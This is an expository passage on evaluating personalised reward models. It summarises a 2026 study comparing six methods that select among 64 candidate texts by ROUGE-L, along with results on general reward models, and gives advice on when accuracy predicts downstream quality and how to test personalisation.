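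### Six personalised models and 64 candidates

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared how well six of the personalised methods choose among finished texts explaining why a product or place would suit a particular person. A language model wrote 64 explanations with a summary of the person in its prompt, and each method picked one. The measure was ROUGE-L, which is higher when more words appear in the same order in the pick and in the person's own text.

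Nobody had compared the candidates, so the experimenters used up to eight of each person's earlier texts to build comparisons for adapting the reward model to that person. In each comparison, they treated the candidate closer to what the person had written as the preferred one.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
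| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |
| Small shared ranker, no preference labels | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |

SynthesizeMe did little better than a random pick, and GPO beat it by 0.073 on Amazon. Ma and colleagues then replaced each user's fitted parameters or past examples with someone else's, which changed the results of every trained method by at most 0.0008. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from what the methods had learned about users in general rather than from adapting to the individual.

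According to Ma and colleagues, this happened because the language model had already used the person's summary to write the candidates, so the candidates differed little in how well they suited that person. Eight texts may also have been too few to reveal anyone's style. Adaptation could still help when the candidates aren't personalised. The experiment also measures similarity to a person's writing, which may differ from what they like to read.

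General-purpose reward models did worse. Across nine datasets, Ma and colleagues compared them with an oracle that picked the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L score. The best reward model achieved 23% of the oracle's improvement over a single answer on one dataset and less than 12% on the others. For titles of scientific papers, one reward model's pick from 64 candidates scored 0.038 lower than a single unselected title. Fine-tuning one of these reward models on the language model's own candidates raised its share of the oracle's improvement to between 22% and 70%, so a mismatch between the training data and the task caused much of the problem.

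In the same study, using the small ranker to steer the language model generally gave results about as good as using it to pick from two to four finished answers, or from one or two for the explanations. Steering saved time but missed most of the improvement available from picking among 64 answers.

### When accuracy is a useful guide

Accuracy is most useful when the test resembles the later use. If a developer wants to choose among finished answers from one language model, accuracy on pairs of that model's answers measures the relevant skill. Research on pooled reward models also gives some support for using accuracy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, looked for tests that need little compute and predict how good a language model will be after training with a given reward model. In LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM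 Judges*, an earlier account of that work, accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of how much people liked the trained model.

A reward model can rank finished answers well but unfinished ones badly, so a developer who uses one to steer an answer word by word needs to test the resulting answers. Developers who use reinforcement learning or choose from a very large set of candidate answers need a judge other than the reward model, because both methods can lead to answers that the reward model overrates. The judge should also check safety and reasoning, which can get worse when developers fine-tune on individual preferences.

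To test whether personalisation itself improves the answers, an experimenter could choose from the same candidates using the person's own weights, another user's weights and a pooled model's weights. The person would then compare the chosen answers without knowing which weights were used for each. If people preferred the answer chosen with their own weights 55% of the time, it would take about 780 independent judgements against each of the two alternatives to show that this wasn't chance. That is 52 people judging 15 pairs each, nearly twice as many people as in the PReF study.
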